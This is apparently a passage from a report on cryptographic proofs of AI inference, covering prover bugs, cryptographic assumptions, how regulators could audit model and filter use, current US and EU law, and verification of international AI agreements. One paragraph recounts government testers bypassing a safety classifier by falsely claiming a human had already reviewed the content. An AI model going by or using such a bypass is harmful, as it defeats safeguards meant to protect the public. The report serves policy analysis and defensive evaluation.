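The project includes two programs for checking proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow, but the team has proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ and meant for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but an attacker would look for a proof on which they disagree, so it would make sense to run the Lean version too in an important dispute.

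The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. Customers can still rely on a correct verifier to reject false statements, no matter how the prover made the proof. However, an error in the prover could make honest proofs fail or reveal the provider's weights. *Sable*, which has no zero-knowledge mode yet, shows how quickly weights could leak. About 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights, and a service that proved a million answers a day would produce that many in about half an hour. If a bug switched off the masking in a zero-knowledge system, the proofs might still be valid, so the provider might not notice the leak.

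Some errors appear only in large computations. The lookup argument from zkLLM catches a forbidden value such as 5 because the value adds the fraction 1/(X + 5) to one side of an equation, so the two sides no longer match. But in a field of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so a prover that used the forbidden value exactly p times could pass the check.

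In *Sable*'s field, p is about 2.1 billion. A short test would never involve that many lookups, but a text of 16,384 tokens on a model with 32 billion weights involves about 700 billion. *Sable* prevents the error by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.1 billion. A program that left out this step could work on short texts but be insecure on long ones. Systems with much larger fields, such as zkLLM, don't have this problem.

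Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes a similar use of Lean at the company Succinct in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. Succinct had developed VEIL, which adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems with only about 3% more work for the prover. VEIL depends on thirty pages of new arguments that had not been peer reviewed, so Dalal used Claude to check the main theorems in Lean. This gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal doesn't consider it a substitute for a thorough review.

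Song labels every technical claim in the description of FlashProve-Next, which makes a reviewer's work easier. The labels distinguish, for example, claims checked in Lean, claims with a proof on paper, measurements and assumptions.

### What if an assumption fails?

Even a flawless proof system relies on assumptions that nobody has proved. *Sable*, for example, limits the chance of error to 2<sup>−103</sup>, but only if its hash function behaves like a random one.

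On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the statement, they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

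The statement names no algorithm and doesn't mention proofs of inference or hardware attestation, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect either scheme. They can still see which assumption each one depends on.

| Scheme | What has to be secure | What could happen if it weren't |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | The hash function BLAKE2b | A provider could prove false statements |
| *Sable* | The hash function BLAKE3 | A provider could prove false statements |
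| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Hash functions | A provider could prove false statements |
| NanoZK (Wang) | Elliptic curves | A provider could switch between different weights with the same commitment |
| zkLLM (Sun and colleagues) | Elliptic curves of a special type | A provider could prove false statements |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker's digital signatures, which usually rely on elliptic curves | An attacker could sign attestations for programs that never ran |

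A weakness in a signature scheme would be much worse for attestation than a single stolen key, because an attacker could imitate any machine that uses the scheme. The chip maker couldn't solve the problem by withdrawing one certificate. GPUs such as NVIDIA's have a built-in identity key, so switching to a new scheme might require new chips.

The announcement also shows that the prover may know more than the verifier. Soundness usually assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography, but the companies with the strongest AI models may be the first to find a way. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government and are keeping the methods secret, which protects the public but prevents outside verifiers from examining them. Nothing suggests that either company could forge a proof of inference, but a verifier who distrusts such a provider has good reason to ask for proofs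 from two systems that make different assumptions.

If an assumption fails later, a provider can replace old proofs more easily than old attestations. If it kept the weights and the transcripts, it can prove the same answers again with a different proof system. An independent party must also have held hashes of both since before anyone could exploit the weakness, and the hash function must still be secure. An attestation can't be replaced in this way because it is a signature about what a machine was running at a past moment.

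## How could auditors and regulators use such proofs?

Suppose a law lets a company offer a powerful model only if an approved filter checks every answer for biological risks. The company keeps its weights secret, and the regulator doesn't want to rely on the company's word. None of the laws described below contains such a rule, but it makes a good test case because enforcing it would require evidence about both the model and the filter.

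### A filter rule from registration to enforcement

| Step | Who acts | What stays secret | What evidence results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the system | Provider files, regulator publishes | Weights, filter, threshold, hidden prompt | Dated public commitments |
| Examine it | Independent evaluator | Weights and test questions | Signed report that names the commitments |
| Commit to transcripts | Provider | All conversations | One hash and one total per day |
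| Challenge a sample | Auditor chooses, provider proves | Weights, filter and most conversations | A proof for each chosen answer |
| Update the system | Provider, then evaluator | The weakness that the update fixes | A new dated entry |
| Investigate a failed proof | Auditor, then regulator | Weights and, where possible, the conversation | A finding of error, breach or attack |

The provider first files separate commitments to the weights, the filter, its threshold, the hidden prompt and the rule for handling blocked answers, each with a start date. Because the commitments are separate, the provider can later replace the filter without registering the model again. The regulator gives each approved filter a number that the law can refer to.

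The regulator also has to decide whether every provider should use the same filter. A single public filter would be easier to study but easier to evade. Approving a different secret filter for each provider would probably be safer, but the regulator would have to examine more filters.

The evaluator then tests the model and filter together, since the filter only has to catch what the model fails to refuse. The provider proves that each answer came from the committed model and filter. The evaluator reports the share of dangerous answers that got through, and the regulator decides whether that share is acceptable.

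Government testers already test safety filters without such proofs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the American and British government AI institutes attacked its classifiers before and after deployment. The testers found that they could bypass the classifier entirely by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. A proof would not have revealed this weakness, because the classifier ran exactly as Anthropic had built it.

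Once the service is running, the provider publishes the number of transcripts from each day and a hash of them. Each transcript records which registered model and filter were in use. It also includes a secret random number, as the commitment to the weights does.

This step conflicts with privacy, because a provider that has deleted a conversation can no longer prove anything about it. The regulator could limit challenges to the first 30 days, after which the provider could delete the text and keep only the hashes. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing, so for them only a hardware attestation made at the time of the answer would work.

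After the provider publishes the day's hash, a public source of random numbers determines which answers the auditor checks, so neither the provider nor a corrupt auditor can influence the choice. Checking 300 answers a day is usually enough to catch large-scale cheating.

But the answers that matter most for this rule are rare. If one request in 10,000 concerns dangerous biology, a daily sample of 300 includes one on only about 3% of days. The auditor should therefore also send dangerous questions from ordinary accounts and demand proofs for the answers. This doesn't affect anyone's privacy, since the auditor wrote the questions.

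Nobody has built a proof that covers both a language model and its filter, so for now a regulator would need a workaround. It could accept an attestation that the filter checked the answer and, for short conversations, ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the model produced it.

### Updates, patches and failed proofs

For a planned update, the provider registers the new version and waits for the evaluator to examine it before switching. The examination could take weeks, which is too long if someone has published a working way around the filter. Computing a new commitment is much faster. If the time scales in proportion to model size, the 39 minutes that Pogorelec gives for FlashProve's test model would fall to less than a minute for a filter with 8 billion weights.

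An emergency rule could let providers add a filter immediately but not remove one. If the old and new filters both have to approve an answer, the patched system blocks everything the old one would have blocked. The evaluator can examine the patched system afterwards, for instance within two weeks. In the meantime, users may see more false alarms, and the provider pays to run two filters.

Changes that loosen the checks would need an evaluator's approval first. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have switched to its retrained biology classifier in August 2026 until an evaluator had confirmed that it still caught the dangerous requests. The law also has to cover breakdowns. If the filter crashes, the provider could stop answering or switch to a weaker registered model.

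When a proof fails, the auditor first checks it with a second verifier and gives the provider a day or two to produce another proof of the same answer. These steps rule out a damaged file or a software crash as the cause. If the second proof also fails, the provider has to preserve its records and produce proofs for more answers from the same machine, hour and customer.

Where failures occur can help auditors identify the cause. Suppose six of 300 answers fail, and the service runs on 50 equal groups of machines. If failures were random, the chance that all six came from the same group would be about 3 in a billion. If all six did come from one group, someone may have tampered with it or loaded the wrong files. Failures spread across the whole service look more like rounding differences.

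The auditor can find out what ran by rerunning the answer with the registered weights on a protected machine at the provider's site and comparing the scores. Rounding changes the scores far less than a different model does. If the provider still can't explain the failure, the regulator should treat it as a breach, because otherwise companies would have a reason to get rid of inconvenient records.

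### What the laws require now

California and New York mostly require large developers to describe their safeguards publicly and follow those descriptions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, explains the reasoning behind California's law. AI changes so fast that lawmakers may get the rules wrong if they act early, or make them too late to be useful, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards while the government gathers evidence and checks their claims. The report says California still has to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

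California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for their models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement to meet opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

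ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, regulators may enforce the law "only in fairly egregious cases". It adds that the law sets no minimum for safeguards and a company can drop a promise by publishing a new policy. A proof of inference would help with verification but not with the other two problems.

According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but must keep the complete versions for five years. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the complete document on the same day as the redacted version. If a court later asked for the complete document, anyone could use the commitment to check that nobody had changed it. This would take a fraction of a second and require no proof of inference.

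New York's law resembles California's. According to Pozza, Scott and White, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment signed in March 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Large developers must describe how they handle the use of third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. This wording seems to require a description rather than an audit.

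Proofs could still be useful under the act, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about following it. If a developer promises in its framework that a biology filter checks every answer, the promise becomes enforceable, and proofs could show whether the developer kept it. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so a customer who received a failed proof could complain but not claim damages under it.

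Section 1428 might also allow a register of commitments to models and filters. Large developers have to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which can prescribe the statement's form and contents. The listed items are ordinary details such as addresses, owners and contacts, and a court would have to decide whether the office could add the commitments.

New York's reporting rules would not cover most failed proofs. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A law on safety filters would need its own deadline for reporting failed proofs.

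The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator more power to investigate. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Article 92 lets the European Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model through its API or source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

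The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, lists input and output filters among its example safeguards. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. A provider that doesn't follow the code can show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Proofs of inference could be part of this evidence, though the Commission would not have to accept them.

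Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and Recital 133 lists cryptographic methods of proving the content's origin as one option. Such a mark can show that an AI system produced a text, but it doesn't necessarily show which weights or filters were involved.

US federal proposals differ mainly in how much access outsiders would get. Quartz reports that President Trump signed an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to models before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. A government that has the weights can rerun the model, so it has little need for zero-knowledge proofs.

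Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that companies above certain size thresholds have at least one qualified independent evaluator review their tests and risk reports, and that the government be able to block dangerous deployments. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. None of these American texts requires proofs of inference, although Anthropic was developing such proofs while it wrote its proposal.

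### Why supporters want to start with model identity

FlashProve followed Anthropic's public promise to build a prototype. Razzaq lists four uses that Anthropic sees for it. Regulators could enforce a rule that providers serve only approved models and confirm that hardware is running inference when an agreement limits AI development. Companies could detect attackers who tamper with their servers, and users could verify where a text came from.

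Such proofs could also be used outside chat. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who says that an advanced cybersecurity model has checked a program for weaknesses. A proof could confirm which model did the check, and customers could compare the code in the proof with the code they received. The proof would not show how many times the developer ran the check, so someone who ran it 20 times could publish only the one favourable answer.

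According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proofs of model identity are tractable and in companies' own interest. A developer wants to know if an employee or attacker has altered its model, so it has a reason to build a system for these proofs before any law requires it. Participants in the May 2026 workshop stressed that no single method would be enough and that many methods were not ready for use at scale.

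FlashProve appeared less than six months later and supports the claim that the problem is tractable, at least for short texts. The commercial argument is less certain so far. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy the system.

### Objections and replies

A regulator needs only a few hundred proofs a day, so it could use them even though proving every answer would take far too much computing time. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is harder to avoid, because a provider could follow the rules in conversations short enough for auditors to challenge and cheat in longer ones. Until proofs can cover longer conversations, auditors would have to rely on attestations or confidential reruns for them.

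People might also mistake a valid proof for a guarantee of safety. The padlock symbol in web browsers caused a similar problem. It indicated an encrypted connection, but many users thought it meant that a website was trustworthy, and Google removed it from Chrome's address bar in 2023. Regulators could reduce this risk by controlling what companies may say about proofs. They should ban the label "Proved safe" but might accept "Registered filter 12 checked this answer" with a link to the evaluator's report, including the share of dangerous answers that got through.

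Small companies may be unable to afford the hardware and experts. The $500 million threshold in the American laws already exempts them from most duties, but this leaves a gap because the best evidence of model substitution comes from resellers, many of them small. A reseller could pass on the developer's proof with the answer instead of producing its own, and the customer could check it without trusting the reseller. Small companies that run open models could use fingerprints that take little compute, such as TOPLOC, since anyone can get the weights needed to check them.

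The most serious doubt is whether ordinary logs, inspections and fines would work just as well. Unlike a proof of inference, an embedded evaluator can talk to engineers, read internal plans and notice a secret model that is never offered to the public. Such an evaluator would probably have easily spotted Anthropic's original plan to weaken Fable 5 for some users.

An evaluator can't watch a million answers a day, and a company can edit its logs before an inspection. Daily hashes of the logs would expose such edits without any zero-knowledge proofs. For a national regulator that can enter the building and rerun answers, registered commitments, hashed logs and confidential reruns probably offer most of the benefit of proofs. Proofs add more when the public doesn't trust the regulator, or when a customer wants to check an answer without anyone's permission.

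Fines also have to be large enough to deter violations. Suppose a provider saves a tenth of a cent per request by skipping a filter. At 100 million requests a day, it saves $36.5 million a year, far more than New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Better evidence would not deter this provider unless courts counted many separate violations. The EU's fines, which depend on turnover, would be a stronger deterrent.

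### Agreements between states

A government that signs an agreement to pause or slow AI training would want to know whether the other side is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Verification is difficult because a data centre can use the same chips to serve an approved model or to train a new one.

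*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a proposal in which inspectors establish that monitored chips only run permitted models and do nothing else. Inspectors could check a sample of the outputs with zero-knowledge proofs or by recomputing them, and they would also need ways to find undeclared computation. This could support a pause on all training. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue.

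A proof of inference can show that a declared answer came from an approved model without giving the weights to a rival state, but it would be only part of the evidence because it can't show that the chips did nothing else that day. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development could fail in this way, because a company or state can move forbidden work to unmonitored chips. Lifland wants companies to report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and wants outside auditors to check the reports.

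Even a small error in such accounts could hide a lot of training. If inspectors can account for 95% of the computing time in a data centre with 100,000 H100 GPUs, the equivalent of 5,000 GPUs is left unexplained. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second each, those GPUs could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 58 days, or one of 10<sup>26</sup> in about 19 months. To enforce an agreement with the lower limit, inspectors would therefore need to account for more of the computing time or visit often enough to notice a long run.

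Other measurements can narrow the gap. The power measurements that participants discussed at the *AViD* workshop may distinguish training from inference without revealing much about the model. In another proposal, inspectors put random data in all the chip memory that the approved model doesn't need, then repeatedly ask for parts of the data back. A machine that has overwritten the data can't return those parts in time. Training is hard to hide from this test because it needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight in a common setup, compared with one byte to serve an 8-bit model.

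Inspectors would also have to control what happens to the outputs. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model generates many answers and is trained on those that score well. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, so an approved model could produce training material for its successor and every proof would still be valid. An agreement would need to limit where outputs can go, or at least require an explanation for large volumes of text that no customer requested.

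*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for states to monitor each other's existing data centres without new chips. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would control access and check the wiring, so neither side would have to examine the inside of a chip. In such a building, recomputing answers on a jointly guarded machine would take far less computing time than producing zero-knowledge proofs of them. The proofs would be most useful where two states can't agree on a machine that both trust with the weights.

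A state might also fear that its rival's proving software could leak the weights by hiding them in the proofs. A FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB, so about 12,400 proofs could hold all 232 GB of the test model's weights. The state could avoid this risk by writing its own prover, since a correct verifier accepts valid proofs from any program.

None of these methods has yet been tested against a determined government. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen already use commercial technology, but they are ready only for cases where the company running the model cooperates and the users have low to medium capabilities. The paper rates none of the 20 adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself.

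Researchers also disagree about which method to develop first. The *AI 2040* plan, as Lui describes it, would start with inference-only verification and add verified training later. Lui supports work on the first stage but warns against putting most of the money and political effort into it. If governments agreed to slow training rather than stop it, inspectors could still use proofs of inference to check the approved models, but they would need another way to check the training.
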